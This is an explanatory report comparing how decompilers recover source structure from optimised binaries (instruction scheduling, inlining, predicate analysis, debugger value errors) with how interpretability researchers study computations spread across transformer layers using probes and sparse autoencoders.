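# What software decompilation teaches about interpreting neural networks whose computations span layers

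## Background: compiled programs, decompilers and transformer layers

A compiler translates a program from the code a person wrote (the source) into instructions a processor can execute (the binary). A decompiler takes a binary and produces readable, source-like code. Analysts use decompilers to study malware and to find or patch flaws in software whose source they do not have. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) traces the practice to Maurice Halstead's work in the 1960s. Widely used decompilers include the commercial Hex-Rays and the open-source Ghidra.

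Interpreting a neural network looks like a similar task. Training produces millions or billions of numerical weights, but nobody writes down the procedure they carry out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out that procedure from the weights and the network's internal activity. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compared this to a programmer trying to turn complicated binaries back into source code. Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, has since likened a network's parameters to a compiled binary.

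Compiled programs and transformers can be compared by how their computations are laid out. Compilers reorder, merge and duplicate code, so a binary is no longer arranged like its source. A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, is a stack of layers. A single computation may span several layers, but many interpretability tools examine one layer at a time.

### From C to machine code

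Here is a small program in C:

```c
static int square(int v) { return v * v; }

int score(int a, int b, int bonus) {
    int base  = square(a);
    int extra = square(b);
    if (bonus)
        base = base + extra;
    return base;
}
```

The function `score` squares its first two arguments. It returns the sum of the squares if `bonus` is nonzero, and only the first square otherwise.

Compilation starts with parsing. The compiler checks the text against the grammar of C and builds a tree, in which `base + extra` is an addition with two branches below it. It then converts the tree into an intermediate representation (IR), a simpler language that isn't tied to a particular processor and in which each statement performs roughly one operation. GCC, a common C compiler, uses an IR called Gimple (Basque, Bajaj and colleagues, 2024, *Ahoy SAILR! There is No Need to DREAM of C*). At this level, the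 `if` has already become a conditional jump.

Optimisation comes next, and it does most of the damage to the layout. The compiler passes over the IR many times, each time rewriting some part of it into a form that runs faster or takes less space and gives the same result. Passes that deal with control flow, according to Basque and colleagues, search for known shapes, such as that of a while loop, and apply the rewrite that belongs to the shape. In `score`, an inlining pass can replace both calls to `square` with copies of its body, `a * a` and `b * b`. Since `extra` has no use when `bonus` is zero, another pass can move the second multiplication inside the conditional. Last of all the compiler emits machine code: it picks instructions, assigns values to the processor's registers and settles the order of the instructions, a step known as instruction scheduling. For an ordinary desktop processor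 running Linux, the outcome could be this:

```
score:
    mov   eax, edi     ; copy a
    imul  eax, edi     ; a * a
    test  edx, edx     ; is bonus zero?
    je    done         ; if so, skip ahead
    imul  esi, esi     ; b * b
    add   eax, esi     ; add it to a * a
done:
    ret                ; return what is in eax
```

The comments and labels are there for the reader; a binary contains only encoded instructions and addresses. The variable names are gone, and so is much of the type information, since the same seven instructions would also work if every `int` in the source were an `unsigned int`. Nothing marks where `square` began and ended, and its body now appears twice. The binary also checks `bonus` before computing `extra`, reversing the order in the source.

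*A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) explains that many different source programs compile to the same binary, so a decompiler cannot in general recover the one a person wrote. The decompiler can aim for code that behaves identically and has as similar a structure as possible.

### From machine code back to C

The standard design of a decompiler comes from Cristina Cifuentes's 1994 doctoral thesis, which grouped seven phases into three modules: a front end specific to the processor, a central analysis independent of both processor and language, and a back end specific to the output language. Later authors divide the pipeline slightly differently, and real tools move back and forth between the stages, but six steps recur.

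**Disassembly** turns bytes into instructions and finds where functions start. Data can sit in the middle of code, and instructions on many processors vary in length, which makes disassembly harder.

**Lifting** translates each instruction into an intermediate representation (IR) much like the one the compiler used. Ghidra's IR is called P-code. Lifting also makes side effects explicit. For example, `test edx, edx` becomes a statement that sets a flag to true if `edx` is zero, and `je` becomes a jump that depends on that flag.

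**Control-flow graph recovery** divides the code into basic blocks and links them by the possible jumps. A basic block is a run of instructions that always execute together, with one entry and one exit. The function `score` has three blocks: the first four instructions, the multiplication and addition in the middle, and the return. Execution can go from the first block to the second or straight to the return.

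**Data-flow analysis** links each computed value to the operations that use it. The value that `score` returns is either `a * a` from the opening block or the sum from the middle one. Many decompilers make these links explicit by giving every assignment its own variable, which is called static single assignment. The resulting data-flow graph does not depend on where the instructions appear. If the compiler had placed the multiplication of `b` at the top, its result would still feed the same addition.

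**Type inference** works out a value's type from how the code uses it. A value used as a memory address is probably a pointer, and a 32-bit register suggests a four-byte integer. For `score`, nothing shows whether the integers are signed, so a decompiler has to use a default.

**Structuring** turns the control-flow graph into `if` statements and loops. One common approach matches parts of the graph against known shapes. The triangle that the three blocks of `score` form is the shape of an `if` without an `else`, so the decompiler can print:

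```c
int sub_401120(int a1, int a2, int a3) {
    int v1 = a1 * a1;
    if (a3)
        v1 = v1 + a2 * a2;
    return v1;
}
```

This is correct and quite readable, but it has one function where the source had two. Results are worse for larger functions. When code fits no known shape, a decompiler of this type uses `goto`, a statement that jumps to a labelled line. Basque and colleagues give an example based on the Linux kernel's job scheduler, in which GCC had duplicated a function call to avoid a test. The structuring algorithm Phoenix produced two gotos that the programmer never wrote. Another algorithm, DREAM, produced no gotos but repeated conditions that appear once in the source. Both outputs kept the duplicated call.

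Compiled code still constrains some of the information that compilation removes, but it keeps almost no trace of other information, and the methods researchers use reflect this difference. In the corpus that Shimane and colleagues assembled, 58 of 61 studies on lifting and 28 of 29 on structuring use classical program analysis. Machine learning dominates the recovery of names, where a tool can only guess from what programmers usually write.

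### Transformer layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each a vector of, say, a few thousand numbers. The vector then passes through the layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token's position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Both compute something from it and add the result:

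$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the collection of vectors, one per position, that enters layer $l$, and $f_l$ stands for everything the layer contributes. Written out, with the usual rescaling steps omitted, $f_l(x) = \mathrm{Attn}_l(x) + \mathrm{MLP}_l(x + \mathrm{Attn}_l(x))$. Applying the update repeatedly from the initial vectors $x_0$ gives

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} f_l(x_l),$$

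so that at any depth the vectors equal the initial ones plus the sum of all that the layers so far have written. This running sum is the residual stream.

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but lets all layers exchange information. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds its negative, so layer 20 can directly read what layer 3 wrote. The stream is also crowded, because an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons have written to the stream for every dimension it has.

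### Features, circuits and the tools that look for them

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", and researchers usually model it as a direction in the space of activations. On this model, the residual stream at one position is approximately a weighted sum, $x \approx \sum_i a_i w_i$, where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the causal requirement that changing a feature's activation should change behaviour related to the property.

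Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so the features interfere. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ have length one and an inner product of 0.2, measuring feature 1 along its own direction returns $a_1 + 0.2\,a_2$. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this by training tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, meaning rarely active, the networks stored more than two, with some interference.

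How accurately features can be recovered depends on the readout method. Suppose a single number encodes two non-negative features, one raising it and the other lowering it. Its positive part recovers one feature and its negative part recovers the other, except on the rare inputs where both are active. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that, for this two-feature case, the error of such a nonlinear readout vanishes as the features become sparser, while every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that its usual sign, neurons that respond to several unrelated things, can have other causes.

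A circuit is a part of a network's computational graph that is small enough for a person to follow. It consists of features, or components such as attention heads (the units that run in parallel within an attention layer), and the connections through which they carry out a computation.

Researchers mainly use two tools to look for features, and each normally examines one layer. One is the layerwise probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from $x_l$. The probe is often a logistic regression, which estimates the property's probability as $\sigma(w \cdot x_l + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher has to choose the property in advance and supply labelled examples.

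A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It has an encoder and a decoder,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x_l + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x}_l = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vector $z$ is several times longer than $x_l$, and each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one direction in a learned dictionary. Training minimises

$$\lVert x_l - \hat{x}_l \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

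The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, the sum of the entries of $z$, pushes most of them to zero, so the SAE must reconstruct each activation from a few dictionary directions. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Counting the nonzero entries would measure sparsity more directly, but the gradient of that count is zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can't use it. Training usually also fixes the length of each dictionary direction at one. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking the entries of $z$ and lengthening the directions to compensate.

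An SAE at layer 10 takes as input the running sum of layer outputs. It may find a direction for "French", but the sum doesn't show whether layer 2 wrote that direction, layer 9 wrote it, or both contributed. Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders, which are dictionaries that cover several layers at once, are attempts to address this problem.

### Computations that ignore layer boundaries

The architecture sets the layer boundaries, where one $f_l$ ends and the next begins, but the steps in a good description of the network's computation may not match the layers one to one. A step may take up several layers, or a layer may hold parts of several steps. Ordinary training adjusts all layers together to improve the final output, and its objective does not reward keeping a step inside one layer.

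*Several layers build one feature in parallel.* Two successive updates give

$$x_{l+2} = x_l + f_l(x_l) + f_{l+1}\big(x_l + f_l(x_l)\big).$$

If the part of $f_{l+1}$ that matters for the feature does not depend on what layer $l$ adds, the last term is close to $f_{l+1}(x_l)$. Both layers then work on the same input, and their contributions add up as if they came from one wider layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) call this arrangement cross-layer superposition in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, where they also speak of "almost parallel branches". In their hypothetical example, a feature that combines two earlier ones is built up over two successive MLP layers. They suggest that this could happen quite naturally in a network with more layers than the computation has steps.

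Some computations are a chain of steps over several layers, in which each step uses the result of the one before. The best-known case is the induction head, which continues repeated text. After seeing "Mrs Dalloway" once, the network predicts "Dalloway" at the next "Mrs". An attention head in an earlier layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it. A head in a later layer attends to a token whose mark matches the current token, and copies it. Elhage and colleagues found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers. *Talking Heads*, an analysis of two language models, found that layers pass information in a similar way through small subspaces of the residual stream, which some layers write to and later ones read from.

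The layers of a standard transformer do not share weights, and each token's vector passes through each layer only once. A network may need the same operation both early and late, for example to look up one fact that identifies a person and then another fact about that person. It must then store the operation in two places. The two copies may differ, because each has to work with the directions used at its own depth.

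The three can occur together, as when two layers jointly compute one step in a chain. All of them differ from persistence, in which one layer writes a feature and the residual stream carries it onward unchanged. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) lists persistence among the reasons features span layers, along with emergence in stages and joint construction by parallel MLPs. A probe may well detect a persistent feature at twenty successive layers even though only one of them computed it.

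The evidence on whether decompilers' methods suit computations that span layers varies in how much ground truth, or independent knowledge of the right answer, it has. Software has the most, because researchers can compile a program from source code they have and compare the decompiler's output with that source. They have done this for rescheduled instructions, inlined functions, and control-flow flattening, which disguises a function by rewriting it as a single loop. The report then covers arguments about whether a network resembles a compiled program, followed by experiments on small networks whose program is known in advance. It ends with trained transformers, which probes and SAEs are meant to interpret and which have no source code to check against.

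## Undoing instruction scheduling: experiments on optimised binaries

Fetching a value from memory can take a processor many cycles, and most processors can run several instructions at once if none of them needs another's result. Red Hat's *possible issues with debugging and inspecting compiler optimized binaries* (2020) explains that compilers therefore move a slow load well ahead of the instruction that uses its result and fill the gap with unrelated instructions. This scatters the instructions from one line of source among those from other lines.

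### Which instructions can change places

Two instructions can swap places unless both use the same register or memory location and at least one of them writes to it. That leaves three kinds of dependency:

- *Read after write:* the later instruction needs the value that the earlier one produces.
- *Write after read:* the later instruction overwrites a value that the earlier one still has to read.
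- *Write after write:* both write to the same place, so their order decides which value remains.

Snavely, Debray and Andrews state these rules formally in *Unspeculation* and also count two instructions as dependent if a chain of dependencies connects them. An instruction also can't normally move above the branch that decides whether it runs.

Adl-Tabatabai (1992), in *Nonresident and Endangered Variables*, gives an example in which a compiler reorders five lines of C:

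```c
d = f + g;     // line 1
b = f - a;     // line 2
*p = a;        // line 3: store a at the address in p
c = a * c;     // line 4
e = b;         // line 5
```

At the start, register `r3` contains `c`, `r4` contains `p` and `r5` contains `a`. In simplified notation, the compiled code is:

```
1   r1 = load f
2   r2 = load g
3   r3 = r5 * r3         ; line 4
4   store r5 at [r4]     ; line 3
5   r4 = r1 - r5         ; line 2
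6   r5 = r1 + r2         ; line 1
7   store r4 at e        ; line 5
```

The first four lines finish in reverse order. Instruction 5 has to follow instruction 1, whose result it reads. It also has to follow instruction 4, but only because the compiler reused `r4`, which contains `p` until that point and `b` afterwards. Instruction 6 has to follow instructions 3, 4 and 5 because they read `a` from `r5`, which the compiler also reused. The source doesn't have this constraint, since it computes `d` first.

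### Single assignment and expression propagation

In static single assignment form every write has its own name, which removes the constraints that come from reused registers:

```
r1_1 = load f
r2_1 = load g
r3_1 = r5_0 * r3_0
store r5_0 at [r4_0]
r4_1 = r1_1 - r5_0
r5_1 = r1_1 + r2_1
store r4_1 at e
```

Each name receives a value only once, so write-after-read and write-after-write dependencies between registers disappear. Only read-after-write dependencies remain, and these are the edges of the data-flow graph. Any order that respects the edges gives the same register values, so most of the scheduler's choices are irrelevant. Where two paths through a function meet, the form uses $\phi$ to select the value that belongs to the path taken. For example, `score` returns $v_3 = \phi(v_1, v_2)$, where $v_1$ is the first square and $v_2$ is the sum.

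Expression propagation then replaces a name with the expression that defines it. Substituting the two loads into `r5_1` gives `f + g`, although three instructions separated the second load from the addition. Similarly, `r4_1` becomes `f - a`. If nothing later uses `b`, the final store becomes `e = f - a`, and the result is equivalent to the source but with two of its lines merged into one.

Memory is harder to handle. Both loads ran before the store through `p`. If the decompiler prints `d = f + g` after `*p = a`, it has in effect moved the loads past the store, which changes the answer if `p` contains the address of `f`. It must either show that the addresses differ or keep the loaded values in temporary variables. Snavely and colleagues treat two accesses as independent if they use distinct offsets from the same unchanged base register, or if they fall in separate regions, such as the stack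 and the global data. Otherwise, their tool treats them as conflicting. A transformer's residual stream is more like memory than like a set of renamed registers, because whether two layers could be swapped depends on how much the later one uses of what the earlier one wrote.

### When scheduling scrambles control flow

On most processors, reordering instructions inside a basic block does not change the control-flow graph. Intel's Itanium was an exception. *Unpredication, Unscheduling, Unspeculation* (Snavely, Debray and Andrews, 2005), the most detailed study of reversing a scheduler, examines this processor.

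Every Itanium instruction specifies a one-bit predicate register and has an effect only if that bit is 1. A compiler can use this to remove branches by turning an `if` and its `else` into a single run of instructions, with one half guarded by a predicate and the other by its opposite. The scheduler can then interleave the two halves. A simple way to restore the branches is to put each guarded instruction behind its own branch, with neighbours sharing a branch if they have the same predicate. The resulting program is correct, but its control-flow graph is large and contains many paths that can never occur.

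**Predicate analysis** determines how predicates are related. An Itanium comparison typically sets two predicates, one to the result and the other to its opposite. Two predicates are complementary if exactly one is true, as in an `if` and its `else`. One predicate dominates another if the second can be true only when the first is, as in nested `if` statements. The analysis carries these relations forward through the control-flow graph, keeps only those that hold on every path into a block, and repeats until nothing changes. In one example from the paper, the source tests `x == 0` and, inside that branch, `y == 0`. The compiler produces five instructions with no branches. The algorithm uses the relations to split these instructions first on the outer test and then on the inner one, and the recovered graph has the same shape as the source.

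This works best when related instructions are next to each other, and scheduling separates them. **Unscheduling** tries to bring them back together. Consider these three instructions, with predicates in brackets:

```
(p6)  r1 = r2
(p7)  r3 = 8 - r1
(p6)  r2 = 8 + r2
```

Read in this order, the three instructions need three tests, which make eight paths. Only four of the eight can occur, because `p6` has the same value at the first test and the third. The third instruction can move up to join the first, because it uses only `r2` and the second uses only `r1` and `r3`. The first can't move down to join the third, because the second reads the value that the first writes to `r1`. Moving the third instruction up lets one test of `p6` cover both instructions that depend on it, which removes the four impossible paths.

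The algorithm scans forwards from each group of instructions and then backwards, because a merge may be possible in only one direction. It merges two groups if their predicates are related and no dependency blocks the move. If predicate analysis shows that two predicates can never both be true, their instructions don't conflict, even when they write to the same register. The algorithm works within one basic block and can join code that was separate in the source.

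**Unspeculation** deals with loads that the compiler moved above a branch. A programmer may test that a pointer is valid before following it, and an ordinary load moved above that test could crash the program. If the Itanium's speculative load fails, it marks its destination register as invalid instead of crashing the program. The mark spreads to any register computed from that one. If a later check instruction finds the mark, it jumps to recovery code that repeats the work.

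To undo this, the tool first moves the load down to the check, together with the instructions that depend on it. It does so only if the same instructions would have to move along every path from a load to that check. Next it has to prove that the recovery code is redundant. Suppose the main code loads `r1` from the address in `r2`, adds 4 to `r2` and sets `r3` to `r1 + 1`. The recovery code subtracts 4 from `r2` and then does all three steps again. The tool names the result of each instruction separately and writes a formula

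$$\Phi = \exists\, r2_0 \,\big[\Psi_{\text{pass}} \wedge \Psi_{\text{fail}} \wedge \Delta\big],$$

in which $r2_0$ is the starting value of `r2`, the two $\Psi$ terms describe the registers at the end of the path without recovery and the path with it, and $\Delta$ states that at least one register differs. Substitution gives $r1 = \mathrm{mem}(r2_0)$, $r2 = r2_0 + 4$ and $r3 = \mathrm{mem}(r2_0) + 1$ on both paths. A constraint solver, the Omega calculator, then finds that no starting value satisfies $\Phi$. A similar test makes sure that every speculative load has an ordinary counterpart in the recovery code, so that genuine errors still occur. If both tests succeed, the tool substitutes ordinary loads and deletes the checks. It gives up on a region if either path contains branches that it can't eliminate, or if the dependent instructions write to memory.

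Snavely and colleagues tried the three steps on nine programs from SPECint-2000, a standard benchmark suite, which they had compiled with Intel's own compiler at its `-O3` optimisation level. Average reductions, relative to the simple conversion with a branch for every guarded instruction or run of them, were:

| Steps applied | Basic blocks | Control-flow edges | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
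| Predicate analysis | 5.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| Predicate analysis and unscheduling | 13.9% | 10.3% | 3.3% |
| All three, with unspeculation | 18.9% | 14.7% | 5.6% |

Unscheduling more than doubled the reduction in blocks. According to the paper, predicate analysis achieved little alone because the scheduler had left only small groups of related instructions side by side. Library code that contained no speculation diluted the overall effect of the last step, unspeculation, which removed about 75% of speculative loads in the programs' own code. The companion paper's results for seven of the programs range from 65% for `vpr` to 92% for `vortex`.

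These percentages measure improvement over a deliberately simple baseline. They don't show how close the output came to the source, because the authors did not compare the two, and a smaller graph is not always more faithful. The stronger result is that the transformations preserve behaviour, which the authors argue for at each step. They promise only an equivalent program. They write that once a compiler has inlined a function, filled in constants and deleted code that is no longer needed, the result may bear very little resemblance to the original.

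Optimisation still degrades the output of later decompilers. In *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026), three language models rated decompiled code most readable when it came from unoptimised binaries and least readable when it came from binaries compiled at `-O3`. Because the ratings reflect all the optimisations together, they don't measure how much of the loss is due to scheduling.

### Stale and premature values in debuggers

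Programmers meet the same reordering when they debug optimised code. A debugger pauses a running program and shows the current line and the values of its variables. It has the source and the compiler's notes on how source and binary correspond, so it starts with far more information than a decompiler. But it has to fit the binary to the order the programmer wrote, whereas a decompiler can print statements in any valid order. *On-Stack Replacement à la Carte* (2017) separates the debugger's task into finding the place in the optimised code that corresponds to a source line and finding the values that the variables should have there.

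The five-line example shows what can go wrong with the values. If the program stops just before instruction 4, the debugger reports line 3, so line 4 appears not to have run, but `r3` already contains the new `c`. That value is premature. If the program stops one instruction earlier, the debugger reports line 4, and the memory at `p` should by then contain `a`. The store hasn't happened, so the value there is stale. After instruction 6, `d` has replaced `a` in `r5`, and the debugger may have no value of `a` to show. A researcher who reads a network at one fixed layer risks the first two errors. The values may be premature if the computation is further along at that depth than the researcher expects, or stale if it is less far along.

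John Hennessy published algorithms for detecting such values in 1982. Copperman and McDowell (1992) explain in *A Further Note on Hennessy's "Symbolic Debugging of Optimized Code"* that the algorithms compare the order of assignments in the source with the order in the compiled code, flag variables whose values would mislead, and sometimes recover the correct values. The algorithms assume that optimised code assigns to each variable at most once per basic block. That was reasonable while variables were stored in memory and debuggers ignored intermediate results in registers, but the assumption failed once debuggers could read a variable from a register. Copperman and McDowell construct a case in which the algorithm reports a variable as misleading even though its value is correct.

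Adl-Tabatabai measured how often reordering causes problems for a debugger in three programs from the SPEC suite and twelve numerical routines, treating every machine instruction as a possible stopping point. At 9% to 21% of these points, depending on the program, reordering had made at least one value wrong or uncertain. If an instruction is late but its inputs are still in registers, the debugger can compute the result itself, which reduced the range to between 6% and 16%. Missing values affected significantly more stopping points than stale or premature ones did. The figures come from a single compiler for the iWarp, a processor that could carry out several operations per instruction, and they don't account for how often a program reaches each stopping point.

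No comparable count seems to exist for current compilers. Recent work measures how often a debugger can show a value. *Towards Threading the Needle of Debuggable Optimized Binaries* (Assaiante, Di Biasio and colleagues, 2026) introduces DebugTuner, a tool that switches off individual compiler passes to measure how much debugging information each one removes. Assaiante later posted results for a development version of the Clang compiler in *Constructing Debug-Friendly Optimization Pipelines from Individual Pass Evaluation*. At the common `-O2` level, variable availability was 78% of that in an unoptimised build, and the debugger could step through 61% as many source lines. Inlining did the most harm. A pass that moves computations later, closer to where the program uses them, ranked second or third depending on the optimisation level. Turning it off improved a combined score for variables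 and lines by 2% to 3%.

Other measurements are less favourable. Stinnett and Kell (2026), in *Debugging Debugging Information using Dynamic Call Trees*, cite earlier work by Assaiante's group in which local variables were available, on average, for 15% to 25% of the theoretical maximum at `-O2` and `-O3`. In Stinnett and Kell's own earlier study, the median variable was available for 50% to 67% of a more realistic baseline. The choice of baseline and the choice of programs each explain part of the spread. Assaiante and colleagues found that the synthetic programs used in previous tests gave different results from real ones. These studies all measure whether a value appears, which is little evidence that it is the right value for the line on display.

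There is no agreed definition of a correct display. Kell and Stinnett (2024), in *Source-Level Debugging of Compiler-Optimised Code*, call the correctness of debugging information an ill-posed problem. In their 2026 paper they argue that every loss is avoidable in principle, since a compiler could, in the extreme case, include a complete unoptimised copy of the program in the debugging information. LLVM's *Dynamic Debugging* documents a similar feature, in which the compiler produces both optimised and unoptimised code and the programmer steps through the unoptimised version. This makes compile times longer and files larger. An analyst who has only the binary can't do the same, because producing the unoptimised version requires the source.

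## Recovering inlined functions: surveys of binaries and learned detectors

When the compiler inlined `square` into `score`, it saved the overhead of two calls. Jia, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *1-to-1 or 1-to-n?*, describe a larger benefit of inlining, which is that the compiler can then optimise the combined code as a single function. Those later optimisations also make inlining hard to reverse.

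### Two copies that no longer match

Suppose a program has a small function that keeps a number within limits, and two other functions call it:

```c
static int clamp(int v, int lo, int hi) {
    if (v < lo) return lo;
    if (v > hi) return hi;
    return v;
}

int brighten(int pixel)         { return clamp(pixel + 40, 0, 255); }
int percent(unsigned char done) { return clamp(done, 0, 100); }
```

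A compiler can copy `clamp` into both callers, simplify each copy and end up with the equivalent of this:

```c
int brighten(int pixel) {
    if (pixel < -40) return 0;
    if (pixel > 215) return 255;
    return pixel + 40;
}

int percent(unsigned char done) {
    if (done > 100) return 100;
    return done;
}
```

In `brighten`, the rules of C let the compiler assume that `pixel + 40` doesn't overflow, so it can test `pixel` directly against -40 and 215, numbers that appear nowhere in the source. In `percent`, an `unsigned char` can't be negative, so the compiler deletes the lower test, leaving this copy with one branch while the copy in `brighten` has two. Because `clamp` is `static`, no other file can call it, so the compiler deletes the original too.

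As with `square`, the boundaries of `clamp` are gone. The call graph, which records which functions call which, has lost both edges to `clamp`. Source functions and binary functions no longer match one to one, since `brighten` contains code from two source functions and code from `clamp` appears in two binary functions. The copies are difficult to match to each other because each has been adapted to its surroundings. Matching would be difficult for much the same reason in a transformer that stores one fact at two depths.

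### How common inlining is

Jia and colleagues compiled 88 C and C++ projects under many combinations of compiler, processor and optimisation level, which gave them about 32 million binary functions. They also had the compilers record which line of source each instruction came from. If a binary function's instructions came from more than one source function, they counted it as containing inlined code. The share of such functions rose with the optimisation level:

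| Programs | `-O0` | `-O1` | `-O2` | `-O3` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 GNU packages | 2.7% | 18.4% | 26.4% | 39.3% |
| 24 programs, including bzip2 | 6.5% | 35.6% | 40.2% | 48.1% |
| 12 projects, including OpenSSL | 22.2% | 34.8% | 39.0% | 46.5% |

The share is above zero even at `-O0`, which turns most optimisation off, because programmers can mark a function for inlining at every level. In the web browser Chromium, it was 6.4% for the debug build and 57.9% for the release build. The highest share was about 70%, in Coreutils, a collection of standard command-line tools, compiled at `-O3` with link-time optimisation. Link-time optimisation lets the compiler inline a function from one source file into another.

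On average, an affected function contained code from two to four other source functions. The maximum was above 2,000, because of long chains of calls in OpenSSL's cryptography code. In about 30% of affected functions, the inlined code itself contained other inlined functions. Half of the inlined functions were longer than the function that received them. In one case, GCC copied a function of 19,083 lines into one of fewer than ten. The short function was the only one that called it, and from `-O1` upwards GCC inlines `static` functions that have only one call site.

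Abusabha, Uhm and colleagues (2025), in *A Deep Dive into Function Inlining*, measure the share of functions that the compiler inlined at least once, so their percentages can't be compared with those in the table. With the LLVM compiler, the mean share was about 33% at each of the levels `-O1` to `-O3`, and 20% when the compiler was minimising code size. Under deliberately aggressive settings, the share in Coreutils reached 79.64%. Inlining a function doesn't always remove the original, because code elsewhere may still need to call it. At `-O3`, the compiler inlined 1,183 of the 2,070 functions in Coreutils and deleted the originals of 997 of them.

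Abusabha and colleagues also compared 62 statistics, such as instruction counts and loop sizes, between unoptimised Coreutils binaries and heavily inlined ones. The inlined binaries had more arithmetic instructions and fewer but larger loops. We can't attribute all of these differences to inlining, because the unoptimised binaries lacked every other optimisation as well.

Both studies use the compiler's debugging records as ground truth, but these are incomplete. Abusabha and colleagues found that the records had no entry for an inlined function if later optimisation had deleted its whole body.

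### Signatures for library code

Many programs inline the same library functions, so a decompiler can start by looking for those. Ghidra and Hex-Rays both keep a database of signatures, which are byte patterns typical of particular library functions, and search the binary for them. This works as long as a function compiles to nearly the same instructions every time.

*Learning to Find Usages of Library Functions in Optimized Binaries* (Ahmed, Devanbu and Sawant, 2021) shows a case where signature matching fails. A short function from a networking project makes four calls, one of them to the library function `strcpy` to copy the text `/mgmt/` into memory. Because the text was fixed at compile time, the compiler replaced the general copying code with instructions that store three numbers. The first is `0x6d676d2f`, whose bytes, lowest first, spell `/mgm`. The second spells `t/`, and the third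 is the zero that ends a string in C. Ghidra recovered the other three calls but printed this one as three assignments. A signature for `strcpy` would need a separate pattern for every form that such simplification can produce.

Ahmed and colleagues measured how well the decompilers Ghidra and Hex-Rays recover library calls. At `-O1`, 87% of the calls that Ghidra reported were correct (its precision), and it found 53% of the calls in the source (its recall). At `-O3`, its precision was 52% and its recall 39%. For Hex-Rays, precision went from 81% to 43% and recall from 53% to 43%. The two levels had different test files, so the size of the drop is approximate. The scores also include calls that the compiler never inlined, which are easier to recover. The scoring could also count a correctly reported library call as an error if the call had arrived inside another inlined function.

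### Matching a control-flow graph inside a larger one

A more flexible approach compares the shape of the code. *BINO* (Binosi, Polino and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for recovering inlined methods of three C++ container classes, `std::vector`, `std::map` and `std::deque`. Compilers often inline these methods, and the resulting code varies with the type of data in the container.

BINO generates small programs that call each method, with marker instructions before and after the call, and compiles them at several optimisation levels. It uses the control-flow graph between the markers as the method's fingerprint. It labels each basic block in the graph with the kinds of instruction the block contains and any function it calls.

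To search an unknown binary, BINO looks for a copy of the fingerprint's graph inside each function's graph. Formally, it needs a map $f$ that sends every block of the fingerprint to a different block of the target, such that each edge $(a,b)$ becomes an edge $(f(a), f(b))$. It then checks the calls and compares the instruction kinds $Q$ of the fingerprint with the instruction kinds $T$ of the target, block by block, using

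$$J(Q,T) = \frac{|Q \cap T|}{|Q \cup T|}.$$

The score over all blocks must reach a threshold of 0.78. The first and last blocks may also contain instructions from the caller, so in those blocks BINO ignores any kind of instruction that the fingerprint lacks.

The evaluation used 555 C++ projects from GitHub, half to choose the threshold and minimum fingerprint size and half to measure performance. At `-O2`, precision was 72% and recall was 56%. At `-Os`, which favours small code, precision was 48% and recall was 45%. BINO found 72% of the inlined methods whose data types were among its fingerprints and 51% of the others, so the fingerprints generalise to some extent.

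BINO identified almost nothing from the shape of the graph alone. In a separate test on 200 projects at `-O2`, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was below 0.01 with only the graph, 0.12 with function calls added and 0.61 with instruction kinds added. Many unrelated pieces of code have the same small graph, so the graph alone was distinctive enough only for methods with many blocks.

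BINO fails when the compiler simplifies inlined code, as the `clamp` example suggests. If the compiler removes a branch, the fingerprint's graph no longer fits. Programs usually call `vector::reserve`, which sets memory aside for a container, straight after creating the container. The compiler then merges the method with the code that creates the container, leaving little to match. At `-O2`, BINO found one of 36 inlined copies of the method. It doesn't attempt methods with fewer than six blocks, which would rule out `clamp` anyway. When a match succeeds, BINO locates the inlined code only to the nearest block.

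### A learned detector, and several calls in a row

Ahmed and colleagues trained a language model, FUNCRE, to read Ghidra's C-like output and find library calls that Ghidra misses. The model first learned to fill in hidden words in 1.2 billion tokens of this output, then trained on labelled examples from 459 projects.

Labels were difficult to obtain because optimisation moves code around until nobody can tell which lines of output came from which call. The researchers therefore added a statement to each library function that assigns a value to a global array. The compiler has to keep the assignment because code elsewhere might read the array, so the statement survives into the decompiled code and shows where the function was inlined. They removed these markers before giving the code to the model. Interpretability researchers can use a similar method by training a network on a task with a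 planted structure and checking whether their tools find it.

FUNCRE slides a window of about 20 lines down each decompiled function and predicts one library function, or none, for each position. It merges runs of identical predictions and discards runs shorter than four. On calls that Ghidra had missed, its precision was 64% and its recall 46%, but files from one project could appear in both the training and the test data. When no project appeared in both, precision was 70% and recall 52% at `-O2`, but both were only 38% at `-O3`. Adding FUNCRE's output to Ghidra's raised recall over all library calls in projects absent from the training data from 33% to 44% at `-O2`.

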